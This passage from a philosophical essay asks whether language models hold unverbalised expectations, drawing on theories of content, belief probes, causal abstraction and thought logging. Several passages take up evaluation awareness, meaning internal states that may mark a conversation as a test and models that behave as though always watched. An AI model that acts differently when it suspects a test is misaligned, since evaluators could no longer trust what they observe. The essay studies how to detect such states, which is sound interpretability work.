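Goldstein and Levinstein argue that the training of a language model is enough like selection for such theories to apply. They think it doesn't matter that mutations are random and weight changes are not, because both processes favour some outcomes over others. Training can also reward anticipation directly. It computes the error on a late token and passes it back through all the earlier computations that contributed, so it can strengthen an early state because it helps with a word several tokens away.

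Davidson's Swampman example poses a problem for theories that make content depend on history. In the example, lightning strikes a swamp and happens to produce a molecule-for-molecule copy of a person. On the classical versions of teleosemantics, Swampman's states have no content, because nothing selected them. Landau and Keren report Shea's response that Swampman's states have no settled content at first but acquire it as he learns from success and failure.

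A network whose weights matched a trained model's by chance would be in Swampman's position. If its weights then stayed fixed, it is not obvious how it could acquire content. It might learn from examples in its prompt, but Harding thinks it is unclear whether such learning counts as stabilising anything. This is awkward because the chance network would predict text exactly as well as the trained one. A network's training history helps explain what counts as an error, but it seems to add nothing to an explanation of what the network does next.

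### Structure and use

Structural theories of representation use maps as their starting example. The distances between marks on a map are proportional to the distances between towns, and a map can show a road that nobody has built yet. In the same way, relations among a network's states might mirror relations among the ways a text could continue.

Goldstein and Levinstein describe an experiment that fits this idea. Shai and colleagues trained transformers, the kind of network behind current language models, on sequences from processes with hidden states. The networks' activations formed the geometric pattern that probability theory predicts for an ideal observer's beliefs about the hidden state, even when that pattern was a fractal. The activations also encoded information about the future beyond the next token.

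But the same structure can fit many things. Yetman discusses a study in which Patel and Pavlick gave a language model 60 colour codes with their names, all from one part of the spectrum, and then asked it to name colours from elsewhere. The correct name was among its top three answers 34% of the time. When they rotated the colour space, which changed the name paired with each code but preserved the relations between colours, the model scored 36%. When they paired codes and names at random, it scored 13%. Yetman takes this as evidence that the model had learned the structure of the colour space. It is also evidence that the structure did not determine which name went with which code, because the model did about as well with the rotated pairing as with the original. The toy unit has hardly any structure, and its two states match "B" and "not B" equally well in either order.

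On use-based theories, a state is about a coming B if it makes the system do what would be appropriate if B were coming. Inferential versions emphasise the state's effects on other states, such as ruling out an ending in C. The state can be about B even if B never arrives, because the system still prepares for it.

Chalmers observes that information works well as a basis for perceptual content but less well for abstract concepts such as democracy. Use works better for abstract concepts but often doesn't determine a single content. He reports that theorists increasingly combine the two. An account of what an expectation is about needs both, since an expectation usually starts from evidence about what is coming and matters because of what it prepares the system to do.

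### Training or present use?

The theories differ on whether training or present use determines the toy unit's content. They therefore differ on whether the unit's activity is an error when it occurs in present use and no B follows.

| Theory | What fixes the content | Is the unit mistaken? |
|---|---|---|
| Information in the current environment | Present use | No. It is only a weaker sign of B than it was |
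| Dretske's learning period | The end of training | Only if training had made it a perfect sign of B, which it had not |
| Causes | Whatever reliably triggers the unit | No. There were two As |
| Function of responding (Neander) | Training | No. It responded to two As, as it should |
| Function of guiding later processes (Millikan, Shea) | Training | Yes. Its role was to prepare the network for B |
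| Structure | The match between the unit's states and the world | No verdict, because an on/off unit has too little structure |
| Use | What later layers do with it now | Yes, if they treat B as coming |

If Millikan and Shea are right and the unit means "B will follow", it is mistaken on 68% of the occasions when it is active in present use. This error rate need not stop it from being a representation, because false alarms can be worth having. Baker and colleagues give the example of a creature that often represents a predator as nearby when there is none, because running away for no reason is much less harmful than being eaten.

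The unit might instead mean "B is 90% likely". That would now be false because B follows only 32% of the time over many sequences, although a single sequence without a B would not be enough to make it false.

A third possibility is that the unit means only that the evidence favours B nine to one. The unit is nine times as likely to be active before a B as before another ending, both in training and in present use, so on this reading it is right in both settings. The mistake occurs later in the network, where some layer combines this evidence with the outdated assumption that half of all sequences end in B. Baker and colleagues call this "misuse", where the information is fine but the system handles it wrongly. An experimenter would have to examine the later layers to find out which description fits.

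The same arithmetic applies to a state that marks conversations as tests. Tests are probably far more common in a researcher's data set than in ordinary use, so a state that reliably indicates testing in that data set could be a poor indicator elsewhere.

### Harding's three criteria

Harding takes the three conditions on which Millière and Buckner report broad agreement (information, use and possible misrepresentation), applies them relative to a particular task, and designs experiments to test for them.

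A probe that succeeds on new inputs is evidence that an internal state carries information about a property (a later section covers probes in detail). To test whether the model uses that information, an experimenter reduces it, leaves everything else unchanged, and checks whether the output gets worse in the expected way. Suppose a model gives "is" a probability of 99% and "are" 1% after "the man with the children". If the edit removes information about singular and plural, and the probabilities move to 50% each, the model was using that information. If the model instead gives "was" 99% and "were" 1%, the edit has disturbed something else.

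Harding's test for misrepresentation starts with an error by the model. For example, the language model BERT might classify "John danced waltzes across the room" as ungrammatical, possibly because it has represented "waltzes" as a verb. To test this explanation, the experimenter changes the activation so that it encodes a noun. If the explanation is right, BERT should then rate the sentence as more acceptable. In the toy example, the experimenter would take a sequence where the unit is active but no B follows, switch the unit off, and check whether the network predicts the actual ending better.

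This test requires the ending to stay the same when the experimenter edits the state. The ending stays the same in the toy example because the network only reads the text. But if someone replaces "rabbit" with "habit" in Claude's activations at the line break, Claude may go on to write "habit". The state would then match the line, but the edit would have changed the line rather than corrected a mistaken expectation. Experimenters looking for mistaken expectations in a language model would do better to use text that somebody has already written.

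Yetman's account is similar but leaves out two of Harding's ideas. He requires that a state carry information about a feature, that the system be able to use the information, that this enable robust behaviour related to the feature, and that the state help cause the behaviour. He does not tie representation to a single task. A map of Toronto that helps someone get from Union Station to the Eaton Centre should also help them on other journeys.

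He also drops the misrepresentation criterion, because accuracy and success don't always go together. A driver who keeps to the highways will do well with a map that gets only the highways right, while someone who holds an accurate map the wrong way round will keep getting lost. These examples show that failure is an unreliable sign of misrepresentation. But they depend on the assumption that a map can be inaccurate, and Harding's criterion requires only that a state can be inaccurate too. It would be strange to drop this requirement for expectations, because a state that could not turn out wrong would not be a prediction.

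Researchers do not always use "representation" in their papers in the same sense as in their own thinking. In 2024, Baker and colleagues informally polled people at a neuroscience conference about which of the three usages they thought in and which they used in their papers. Some used a looser sense in their papers than in their thinking, but nobody used a stricter one. A paper may therefore report that a layer "represents" the next word based on a correlation, even if its authors believe that the layer has a causal role.

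### Inheriting content from an algorithm

A system can use an internal state in many ways, and we can't tell what the state represents just from knowing that it has some effect. In *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025) propose a more exact connection between a state's causal role and its content.

The main example is a task with two pairs of items, such as two shapes and two faces. The network has to decide whether the pairs are alike, meaning that both contain matching items or both contain different ones. A simple algorithm for this has two intermediate variables. SHAPES records whether the shapes match, and FACES records whether the facial expressions match. The answer is "yes" if SHAPES and FACES have the same value.

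A network implements this algorithm if there is a suitable translation between the network's states and the algorithm's variables under which interventions have matching effects. In symbols, τ(Run(L_i)) = Run(H_ω(i)). On the left, the experimenter makes a change i to the network L, runs it, and uses τ to translate the result into the algorithm's terms. On the right, the experimenter uses ω to translate the change, applies it to the algorithm H, and runs H. The two results must agree for every change that the translation covers.

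Geiger and colleagues assume that the inputs and outputs already have content. FACES then means "these two faces have the same expression" because it sits between those inputs and outputs, and whatever implements FACES in the network inherits that meaning. In a network trained on the task, researchers found the match only after rotating the space of activations, which let them examine directions that cut across many units rather than any particular group of units.

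For the couplet, the algorithm might have a variable ENDING that the first line sets and that guides both the middle and the last word of the second line. An experimenter can test this by swapping states between poems, as Ma and Rui did. If the new line follows the other poem's rhyme throughout, the state implements ENDING, and it is about the coming word even though that word doesn't exist yet. Their results lend some support to this for Gemma-3-27B. In the other models, the state at the line break carries information about the rhyme, but on this account that gives little reason to say the state is about the rhyme.

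Error is harder to explain. Suppose we describe the toy unit with the rule "active when B is coming". The rule has exceptions, which we would like to call the unit's mistakes. But a more complicated rule, such as "active after two As, or after a C and then an A", might have no exceptions, so the unit would never be wrong. Geiger and colleagues acknowledge that misrepresentation seems to depend on preferring the less exact description. They suggest that the simpler rule may be more useful for prediction, or that a larger system may treat the exceptions as errors and tend to correct them.

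Training corrects such errors because every wrong prediction adjusts the weights, but this correction stops once the weights are fixed. So this account, which is mainly about present causes, may still need the network's history to identify which of the network's states are mistaken.

The choice of which translations to allow also matters, because if any translation would do, far too many systems would count as implementing an algorithm, and their states would inherit content too easily. Most interpretability researchers allow only linear translations, such as rotations, but nobody has shown that networks always encode things linearly.

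### A word, a sound or an animal?

Even if the state at the line break passes all these tests, it could still stand for the word "rabbit", the sound that rhymes with "grab it", or the animal. Which of these it stands for affects whether the expectation comes true. If the line ended in "bunny", only an expectation about the animal would be right. If it ended in "habit", only an expectation about the sound would be right.

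Philosophers have argued about a similar case for decades. Cells in a frog's brain respond to small moving spots and lead the frog to snap at them. Baker and colleagues note that there is still no agreement on whether these cells represent food or small moving objects. Experiments in which frogs attack worm-shaped cardboard cut-outs show which features trigger the response, but not whether the frog has mistaken cardboard for food or correctly represented a moving, worm-shaped object.

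In neural networks, researchers can look for cases where different candidates for what a state is about lead to different predictions. A state about the animal should resemble the model's states for "bunny" and the French "lapin", while a state about the sound should resemble the one for "habit". Some evidence suggests that Claude 3.5 Haiku uses states more abstract than words. Goldstein and Levinstein report that the same internal features became active for the same concept in English, French and Chinese, and that separate parts of the network handled the final wording. But a model that plans a rhyme also needs the sound, and one activation can carry information about several properties. The "rabbit" state at the line break may therefore represent both the animal and the sound.

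Harding allows that it may be indeterminate which of two properties a state represents if the two always occurred together in training and no experiment can change the information about one without changing the other. This could easily happen with evaluation awareness, because test scenarios are often artificial and contain some obvious temptation to misbehave. A state that is active in them might represent a test, a made-up story or a temptation, and only the first would amount to suspecting a test.

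Harding concentrates on properties of a model's input, such as parts of speech, and Geiger and colleagues start from inputs that already have content. Their methods are well suited to showing that a state stands for a coming word, but they don't by themselves explain how a state could stand for something outside the text. This hardly matters for the couplet, where the model only needs to anticipate a word. But a suspicion of being tested has to be about more than the words in the prompt, because a test is something that developers carry out.

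### Is content only a gloss?

Difficulties like these lead some philosophers to doubt that there is a fact about what an internal state represents. Frances Egan defends a deflationary view, most recently in *Deflating Mental Representation* (2025). On her account, the mathematical function that a mechanism computes is an essential part of a computational explanation. Saying that the mechanism represents edges or prey adds a gloss that connects the mathematics to whatever we wanted to explain. Theorists choose the gloss partly to suit their purposes.

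For the toy unit, the explanation would consist of its inputs, its weights and its effects on later layers. "It represents that B is coming" would be a convenient way to describe how these help the network predict endings. Someone studying how the network detects repeated letters could say that the same unit represents two As, and neither description would be wrong.

Baker and colleagues argue that what we take a state to represent depends on how we describe the system's task. The texture of a maze's walls is irrelevant if a rat's task is to find its way along the corridors, but it matters if the task is to find food by any route, including climbing out. They conclude that there are many legitimate ways of being a representation, which makes it much less important to ask which one is real. Williams and colleagues similarly doubt that there is one true way to divide a network into parts, and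 think researchers should judge a division by how well it supports explanation, prediction and intervention.

Evidence still constrains the choice of gloss. If the toy unit represented an ending in C, switching it on would make the network favour C, and an experiment would show that it doesn't. Critics also object that a gloss needs someone to give it, and that the theorist's own thoughts presumably have content without anyone else glossing them. A deflationist can reply that states inside a brain or a network differ from the thoughts of a whole person, but would then have to explain where people's thoughts get their content.

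Deflationism would leave the practical use of this research mostly intact. Developers could still find a state that affects how a model behaves in tests, change it and see what happens. But they could no longer assume that there is always a further fact about what the model expected. If "this is a test" and "this is a made-up story" explained everything the state did equally well, neither would be the state's real meaning.

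## When is a representation enough like a belief to be called an expectation?

Even if the state at the line break has a definite content, that the line will end in "rabbit", it might not be an expectation. A farmer can hope that it will rain tomorrow, while a forecaster expects it and the organiser of a village fête merely supposes it ("if it rains, we'll need the hall"). Someone reading a novel may represent only that a character believes it. All four cases involve the same content, but it leads these people to do different things.

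Language models can keep a character's beliefs apart from the facts. If a capable model is told that Anna believes a red cup is blue, it answers "blue" when asked what colour she thinks it is and "red" when asked what colour it is. In *Belief–Reality Separation Lives in Routing over a Shared Value Slot*, Steele, Wen and Han (2026) traced this to two mechanisms. One is a slot that holds a value such as "blue", and the other routes a question to either Anna's view or the facts. When they moved the slot's contents from one side to the other, the result shifted 87–95% of the way in three models, which suggests that the slot does not record whether its value is a belief or a fact. A probe that read only the slot would find "blue", but it could not show whether the model took the cup to be blue or took Anna to think so.

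Expecting also differs from intending in what philosophers call direction of fit. If a forecaster expects rain and none falls, the forecast was wrong, but if a cook sets out to make soup and ends up with stew, the mistake was in the cooking, not the intention. Friedman and Duede (2026), in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, report that Williams compared states like the one at the line break with five marks of intention, including commitment and a place in wider planning, and concluded that the evidence supports only some of them. The "rabbit" representation may therefore be partly a plan, and to call it an expectation we need to know what belief-like states do.

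### Four requirements for a belief-like state

Economists and decision theorists usually infer beliefs from choices. If someone can have either a dollar if it rains or a dollar if it snows, their choice shows which they think is more likely. A language model can't collect the dollar and may not care about money, but researchers can inspect its activations completely. In *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, Herrmann and Levinstein (2025) therefore look for beliefs inside the model, in the form of a mechanism that marks a sentence as true or false, perhaps with some degree of confidence, and helps determine the output. They propose four requirements for such a mechanism: accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use.

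Accuracy requires the marks to be mostly right on questions we would expect the model to know the answer to, because true beliefs should help explain why a model performs well. If a state tracked the truth badly and its errors made no difference to performance, calling it a belief would explain nothing. Herrmann and Levinstein considered requiring reasonable beliefs instead of true ones, since a model could be trained on falsehoods. They decided against it because it is hard to say which falsehoods a model should reasonably believe after training on most of the good text on the internet.

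High accuracy alone doesn't show that a probe has found a belief. Researchers have to test probes on settled facts, which share properties besides being true, such as being easy to verify online or being believed by most Westerners. A probe with a high score may be detecting one of those properties instead. Some high-scoring probes failed when the sentences contained negations.

Coherence requires the marks to be consistent with one another and the method to work on combinations of sentences, such as "Paris is in France and Proust was a French author". Rewording a sentence without changing its meaning should not change the result. For degrees of belief, which philosophers call credences, consistency means obeying the rules of probability.

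Suppose a probe gives 0.8 for "it will rain" and 0.6 for "it will not rain". The two numbers add up to 1.4 when they should add up to 1. Someone who priced bets this way would pay 80 cents for a ticket worth a dollar if it rains and 60 cents for a ticket worth a dollar if it doesn't, and would lose 40 cents whatever the weather. The readings can't both be accurate measures of one coherent credence about rain. Dividing each by 1.4 gives 0.57 and 0.43, which add up to 1, but this doesn't show that the model uses those numbers. The probe might also be measuring a coherent state badly.

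Herrmann and Levinstein give three reasons for requiring coherence. The standard theories of rational belief require it, a measurement should not depend on wording, and without it we could not understand the model as having roughly one view of the world. Coherence is also easy to test on questions nobody can answer. For example, the model's credences that the number of stars in the Milky Way is odd and that it is even should add up to 1. But coherence alone is too weak a test. What most Westerners believe may be fairly coherent, and so may the facts of an imaginary world. A detective's picture of a case could pass even if the model treated it as fiction.

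Uniformity requires the same method of reading the state to work for different subjects, such as cities, numbers and job applicants. This matters partly because researchers can't use a method that works only for cities to find out what a model believes about anything else. Herrmann and Levinstein accept that a model might track truth piecemeal, in which case they would say that it has beliefs in some sense but no single belief-like representation. Uniformity is not enough by itself either, since a direction in the activations that marked long sentences could work equally well for every subject.

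The use condition requires the model to rely on the state as it would on a belief. An experimenter can test this by changing the model's internal mark for a statement from true to false and checking whether its answers get worse. This is harder than changing a plural noun and checking the verb, because the effects of a belief depend on the model's other states. For example, true beliefs are equally useful to an honest speaker and a liar, but the two will produce different text. A state that affects the output is also not necessarily a belief, since a goal or a habit of style can affect it too.

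All four requirements come in degrees. People's beliefs are not perfectly coherent, and Herrmann and Levinstein don't demand perfection from models. The better a state meets the requirements, the more useful it is to think of it as a belief, and if no state met them, attributing beliefs to the model would probably not help. Herrmann and Levinstein don't say how to weigh one requirement against another, such as high accuracy against poor coherence. *Truth-value judgment in language models* (2024) is stricter, and holds that a probe whose results are incoherent has failed to reveal belief. *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models* (2026) found little exact coherence but still uses probability theory as the standard and measures how far models depart from it. The graded approach seems better for both people and models, although it means "belief-like" has no sharp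 boundary.

### Testing the requirements together

Mendozza and Søgaard (2026), in *LLM Beliefs Are in Their Heads*, tested language models against all four requirements. They trained linear probes on the activations between layers and on single attention heads, the components that bring in information from other tokens. Large models were strongly sensitive to truth, and steering along the probes' directions reliably changed the models' behaviour. Coherence was moderate. The truth directions were consistent across subjects when the probes' training data were diverse, and the results for single heads were particularly encouraging. Mendozza and Søgaard conclude that language models can have propositional attitudes on some standard accounts of belief, such as minimal functionalism, which requires only that a state play a suitable causal role.

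Testing the requirements together makes it harder to explain the results by one coincidence in the data. But the result for uniformity depends on the probes' training data. The model may have one way of marking truth that a probe trained on narrow data fails to isolate, or it may have several that the probe combines into something that works on average. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) gives some support to the second explanation. It found truth directions reliable mainly when a model only had to recall a fact. They became unreliable when the model had to compute and store intermediate results, and they changed when the prompt included an instruction to judge correctness.

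Anthropic's work on Claude also suggests that the model's knowledge is piecemeal. According to The Decoder's *AI models don't have a unified "self"* (2026), Claude uses one mechanism for the fact that bananas are yellow and a separate one to confirm that the statement "Bananas are yellow" is true. A probe for the truth of statements might therefore miss the state that leads the model to write "yellow". That state would be the more important one to find when studying unverbalised expectations.

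Steering is also only partial evidence of use, because pushing an activation along some direction can change an answer even if the model doesn't normally rely on that direction. In *Truth probes follow the persona, but the answer doesn't go through them*, Ghosh (2026) asked models from four families to answer as a European scholar living in 1500. The models then affirmed 41–89% of the falsehoods that people believed in 1500, compared with 3–6% without the persona, and the truth probes also shifted towards "true". Removing those truth directions reduced the persona's effect on the answers by only 0–13%, though it should have undone most of the effect if the models had used the directions to produce the answers.

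Even a probe at the position of the answer, whose readings correlated with the answers at 0.82 to 0.94, accounted for only 1–18% of the effect. Ghosh tested only linear probes and is less sure about the mechanism than about the effect. Answering in character is also different from answering plainly, so the finding doesn't contradict Mendozza and Søgaard. But it shows that testing whether a model uses a state requires removing the state as well as amplifying it.

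### Does a model's confidence obey the rules of probability?

Researchers have mostly judged a model's confidence by its calibration, or how closely that confidence matches the share of claims that turn out true. Calibration does not guarantee coherence. A system that gives every statement a probability of 0.5 is perfectly calibrated on a test with equal numbers of true and false statements, but it would also give 0.5 to "it will rain or it will not rain", which is certain.

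In *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models*, Matta, Naphade and Zou (2026) found that real confidence estimates have similar problems. Estimates that looked well calibrated were lower for logically easier questions 31% of the time, which is like thinking rain tomorrow morning is more likely than rain tomorrow. Common methods of reducing calibration error left such violations unchanged. Training on human feedback and letting the models reason in writing made the estimates more useful, but did not make them coherent. Matta and colleagues conclude that we can't interpret current estimates as coherent probabilities.

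A model may still have an orderly internal state that the usual ways of estimating its confidence distort. For example, probes recovered a signal from forecasting models that was better calibrated than the probabilities those models wrote down. But calibration was the test there too, so the signal may not be coherent either.

It can also be unclear what a model's confidence is about. Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer (2026), in *LLMs Learn Different Forms of Metacognition*, trained ten models to predict whether they would answer factual multiple-choice questions correctly. On questions close to the training data, the models' confidence tracked their accuracy. In other domains it tracked how concentrated their answers were, so a model that always gave the same wrong answer would seem confident. A confidence score that looks like an expectation of being right may therefore reflect only how concentrated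 the model's answers are.

### From beliefs to expectations

Most of these tests give the model statements that are already true or false. An unverbalised expectation has no such statement in the prompt. An experimenter could add "The next line will end in 'rabbit'" and probe for truth, but this would test how the model evaluates a suggestion, and the suggestion might create the expectation. Herrmann and Levinstein say in a footnote that researchers may need to look more at how models themselves represent possibilities, rather than at sentences. Studying expectations seems to require this.

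The accuracy requirement also needs changing for expectations. Herrmann and Levinstein exclude future events from their test sets because nobody yet knows the answers. With expectations, the experimenter can wait for the outcome, but one outcome is little evidence of how good a credence was. If someone gives rain a 70% chance and it stays dry, they may still have judged the evidence perfectly. The usual solution is to score many predictions with a rule that rewards people for stating their real credences. Under the Brier rule, a person who states a credence of x receives 1 − (1 − x)² dollars if the event happens and 1 − x² if it doesn't. By their own estimate, someone whose real credence is 0.7 will receive 79 cents on average if they state 0.7, but only 75 cents if they exaggerate to 0.9.

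When an artificial process generates the data, researchers can check whether an expectation fits the evidence, regardless of whether it comes true. Shai and colleagues did this by comparing specially trained networks with an ideal observer. *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context* (2026) makes the same comparison for ready-made language models, using long sequences from 40 processes with hidden states. Two beliefs about a hidden state can give the same prediction for the next symbol but different predictions for later ones. Linear probes recovered more about the observer's belief than the next-symbol probabilities alone could explain, and across the 40 processes this extra amount rose and fell with the amount expected in theory. This restores something like the standard of reasonableness that Herrmann and Levinstein gave up as impractical, at least for processes that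 an experimenter has designed.

Expectations come in degrees, so a representation that only marks true or false is not enough. The degrees may not lie along a straight line in the activations. The forum post *belief manifolds and how to steer along them* describes work by Sarfati and colleagues in which Llama 3.2 1B read numbers drawn from a distribution and predicted the next one. As they varied one property of the distribution, the model's internal states traced a curve. A linear probe, or steering along one direction, could miss part of such a structure, so uniformity for expectations may have to mean a common shape rather than a common direction. Uniformity should also hold over different distances, so that a method for finding what a model expects next also works for what it expects ten words later.

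Expectations differ from beliefs most in how they change over time. Beliefs about settled facts can stay the same for years, but an expectation should respond to new information and end when the event occurs. Someone who has watched the 9.15 train leave no longer expects it. Bayesian theory describes this revision with the rule P₁(A) = P₀(A | E). The new credence in A is the old credence in A given E, where E is everything learned in between.

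Suppose that at breakfast a rational forecaster's credence in rain is 0.6. Dark clouds gather by noon on 90% of days when it later rains and on 30% of days when it doesn't. If the clouds appear, the credence should rise to 0.54/0.66, or about 0.82. If they don't, it should fall to 0.06/0.34, or about 0.18. The probability of clouds is 0.66, and weighted by how likely each is, the two new credences average 0.6. The forecaster therefore can't predict at breakfast that the credence will rise on average. Mathematicians call this the martingale property.

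*From Drift to Coherence* (2026) tested the martingale property by having language models generate a series of answers to the same question. The models' probabilities drifted early in the series, violating the property, but settled into a coherent distribution after enough answers. The test examined generated answers, so internal states might be more or less coherent.

Herrmann and Levinstein leave open whether a model's beliefs must meet any requirements over time. They note that philosophers disagree about such requirements even for people, and that a deployed model may keep no memory between conversations. These are good reasons not to require stability across conversations. Within a single text, however, it is hard to see why we should call a state an expectation if no evidence would change it and it stayed the same after the event. Activations change from token to token, so a model can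 meet a requirement that its expectations update within a text.

A model should use an expectation both to prepare for an event and to respond if the event doesn't happen. If a model reads a couplet whose first line ends in "grab it", a state that represents "rabbit" should make the model readier for words that lead up to a rabbit. If the second line ends in "habit" instead, the model should stop treating the rabbit as part of the poem.

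### Believing or merely accepting

Suppose a wedding planner thinks there is a 30% chance of rain. She hires a marquee, orders umbrellas and has the band set up indoors. She takes for granted in her planning that it will rain, although she would bet against it. In 1992, the philosopher Michael Bratman called this attitude acceptance. A person who accepts something treats it as a sufficient basis for action, whether or not they believe it.

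Friedman and Duede object that the usual tests with probes can't tell acceptance from belief. An accepted claim also affects what a system does, may turn up in many domains, and has to fit with the other things the system accepts. Testing for accuracy doesn't separate the two either, because researchers test it on settled facts, such as Paris being in France. People nearly always accept what they believe about such facts, since they have no practical reason to assume otherwise. Accuracy could be more useful in a case like planning a trip, where someone who assumes it will rain whenever the chance is 30% will usually be wrong.

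Philosophers distinguish belief from acceptance in people by varying the evidence and the practical stakes separately. An experimenter could keep the forecast at 30% and make the consequences of the guests getting wet much worse. If the planner's state is a belief, it should stay the same while her decision changes. If it is an acceptance, it may appear only when the stakes rise. The experimenter could then keep the stakes fixed and change the forecast to 5% or 70%. A belief should change with the forecast, whereas an acceptance could stay the same as long as hiring the marquee remained sensible.

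The same design could work for a language model, provided the experimenter measured the internal state as well as the final answer, because the answer may depend on the stakes whether or not the internal state does. *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* (2026) takes the helpful precaution of eliciting a model's beliefs and actions in separate contexts so that one doesn't influence the other. The distinction would matter in screening patients for chronic kidney disease, a task included in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026). A doctor may reasonably order a test for a disease that the patient probably doesn't have. If a model's internal estimate of the disease rose only because missing it would have worse consequences, that would count against calling the estimate a belief.

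Varying the stakes without varying the evidence is difficult. A prompt in which thousands of lives depend on the next action is more typical of a safety test or a story than of an ordinary request. If an internal state that marks tests became more active, it might be responding to the stakes as evidence of a test, as a belief should. The experimenter would need to change the stakes without giving any clue about whether the scenario is real, for example by varying the size of a refund within the range customers usually request.

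Fragmented beliefs could also explain changes across contexts. On some accounts, people's beliefs are divided into fragments, and different situations bring out different ones. Someone may recall a colleague's name at the office but not at the supermarket. To distinguish fragmentation from acceptance, an experimenter could change the setting while keeping the stakes the same. A fragmented belief might still change, but an acceptance that depends only on the stakes should not.

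Two existing experiments come close to testing this contrast. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive* (2025) measured models' prior beliefs, then told the models to persuade a judge whose persona might conflict with those beliefs. The models were more persuasive when they argued in line with their prior beliefs, so positions they already favoured differed measurably from positions they took up for the debate. That evidence comes from what the models wrote. Ghosh's experiment examined a model's internal representations, and its result is less encouraging because the truth probes followed the persona of the scholar from 1500. The probes seem to have measured what a model treats as true for the task rather than what it would hold true in any context.

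Friedman and Duede think that designing a suitable data set for probes would be a research project in itself, and they conclude that researchers should start from behaviour in varied settings. Even given their objection, meeting the four requirements is still evidence that a state is belief-like. But the objection means that a state could meet all four in the usual tests and still not be an expectation.

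### Generalised attitudes and thought logging

Chalmers avoids some of these disputes with his generalised propositional attitudes, which even a thermostat can have. He also loosens the idea of content. A mouse's map-like representation of places has content in this looser sense because it presents the world as being a certain way and can be wrong, even though it isn't structured like a sentence. V-JEPA's predicted vectors could then count too, even though no sentence captures exactly what they predict. Chalmers also expects that researchers may replace "belief" and "desire", which are vague terms from everyday psychology, with more precise categories.

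Chalmers's main challenge to researchers is "thought logging", which means using the computational facts about an AI system and relevant facts about its environment to produce a running list of its attitudes. In his example, a chess program's log records the goal of winning, then a judgement with credence 0.8 that moving the queen to f8 will win, then the goal of making that move, and finally the move. A complete log may be impossible, because anything that believes p arguably also believes "p or q" for every q, so Chalmers suggests recording only active attitudes, or only the most significant ones. An extended log would also record the reasons for each attitude and the mechanism responsible for it.

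Existing methods can partly record what a model expects. An ordinary probe looks for one proposition that a researcher chose in advance, so it can't discover an expectation that nobody thought of. Sparse autoencoders, which break an activation into a few active features out of millions, are more open-ended, but they mostly find concepts such as "rabbit" rather than whole propositions. A model's written reasoning comes in sentences, but it can be inaccurate or incomplete, and by definition it leaves out unverbalised states. Anthropic's natural language autoencoders go further by producing readable text, but if that text mentions a test, the researcher still has to work out whether the model suspects a test, imagines one or is processing someone else's suspicion.

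Every log entry must include both an attitude and a content. For the couplet, the entry might be either a judgement, with credence 0.6, that the line will end in "rabbit" or a goal of ending it that way. Chalmers notes that probes apply to belief-like attitudes but don't obviously extend to goals. To choose between the two entries, a researcher would need to vary the evidence about the ending and, separately, the reasons for wanting it.

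Setting aside whether a system has a mind lets this research go ahead, but it also limits what the findings can show. If a thermostat can have generalised attitudes, finding one in a language model doesn't show that the model understands anything or is conscious. Searle could accept every entry in a thought log and still deny that any of them recorded a thought. Chalmers treats the search for genuine mental states as a separate project. He suspects that there are several notions of belief and that disputes over which is the real one are at least partly verbal.

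The concession doesn't remove the difficulty about acceptance, because believing and accepting respond differently to evidence and stakes, whether or not the system has a mind. If training has led a model to behave as if someone were always watching, whatever the evidence, a log entry of "expects a test" would be wrong even in Chalmers's generalised sense.

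## Must an expectation show up in behaviour to be attributed?

If training has made a model cautious in every conversation, it behaves as though it expected a test, even if none of its internal states represents one. Another model could have an internal state that represents a test but never affects what it writes. Whether either model expects anything depends partly on whether an expectation is an internal state or a pattern in what a system does and would do.

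### Inner states or patterns of behaviour

Representationalists, such as Jerry Fodor and Fred Dretske, think that an expectation is an inner state. *The Language of Thought Hypothesis*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, explains Fodor's version with Mary, who walks to the refrigerator because she believes there is orange juice in it and wants some. On his account, something in Mary means "there is orange juice in the refrigerator" and plays the role of a belief. She can reason from it, and it causes the walk together with her desire for juice.

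Interpretationists, the best known of whom are Davidson and Daniel Dennett, start from behaviour. As Goldstein and Levinstein explain the view, a system's desires are the goals that its actions promote, and its beliefs are whatever would have to be true for those actions to promote them. An interpreter therefore has to attribute beliefs and desires together. If Mary walks to the refrigerator and we assume she wants orange juice, the walk suggests that she thinks there is some inside. If she wanted to avoid orange juice, the same walk would suggest that she thought there was none.

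Dennett's method is to treat the system as rational, work out what it ought to believe and want given its situation and purpose, and predict that it will act accordingly. DeVita (2026), in *How Should We Interpret Large Language Models?*, objects that this is too generous, since we could explain a robot vacuum cleaner by saying that it wants to clean the flat. An interpretationist can reply that we don't need to, because "it turns when it bumps into something" predicts the vacuum cleaner's behaviour about as well. That reply is less useful for language models, because nobody has an equally simple description that predicts what they will write.

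### The chess program and its queen

In a 1977 review of one of Fodor's books, Dennett recalled the designer of a chess program complaining that a rival program "thinks it should get its queen out early". This was useful to know, since an opponent could usually count on chasing the queen around the board. But according to Dennett, nothing in the program explicitly represented anything like "I should get my queen out early".

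In *Inexplicit Information*, Cummins (1986) describes two ways this could happen. Suppose the program considers its least valuable pieces first and looks at queen moves only if no other move scores well enough. Its designers wrote the scoring mainly for the middle and end of the game, so it favours aggressive moves. Few opening moves are aggressive, so the program soon rejects the other pieces and turns to the queen. Alternatively, the program might have weak tactics for controlling the centre, which good opponents exploit until only the queen can protect its knights. The habit then depends as much on the opponents as on the program.

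Fodor replied by distinguishing representations from the rules for handling them. The chess program represents the positions of the pieces, but it can follow a rule without representing the rule. People do this too when they draw a logical conclusion without consulting a rule of logic. Fodor required an explicit representation only when a belief acts as a cause in someone's thinking. His slogan was "No Intentional Causation without Explicit Representation". For example, most people believe that there are no elephants on Jupiter, but the belief needs no representation of its own until they reason with it. Since the program never consults a rule about bringing out the queen early, Fodor's theory doesn't require it to represent one.

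This answers the objection to Fodor's theory, although the designer's remark is as useful as before. Fodor and Dennett disagree more about whether such a useful description is enough for the program to have a belief than about how the program works.

Cummins thinks that even if a chess program contained the instruction "if it is early in the game, deploy the queen", carrying it out would not amount to believing it, just as a rubber band that stretches when pulled doesn't believe that it should stretch. He thinks a belief must at least be available as a premise in reasoning and open to revision in light of evidence. Unlike the instruction, the program's record of the board could meet those conditions.

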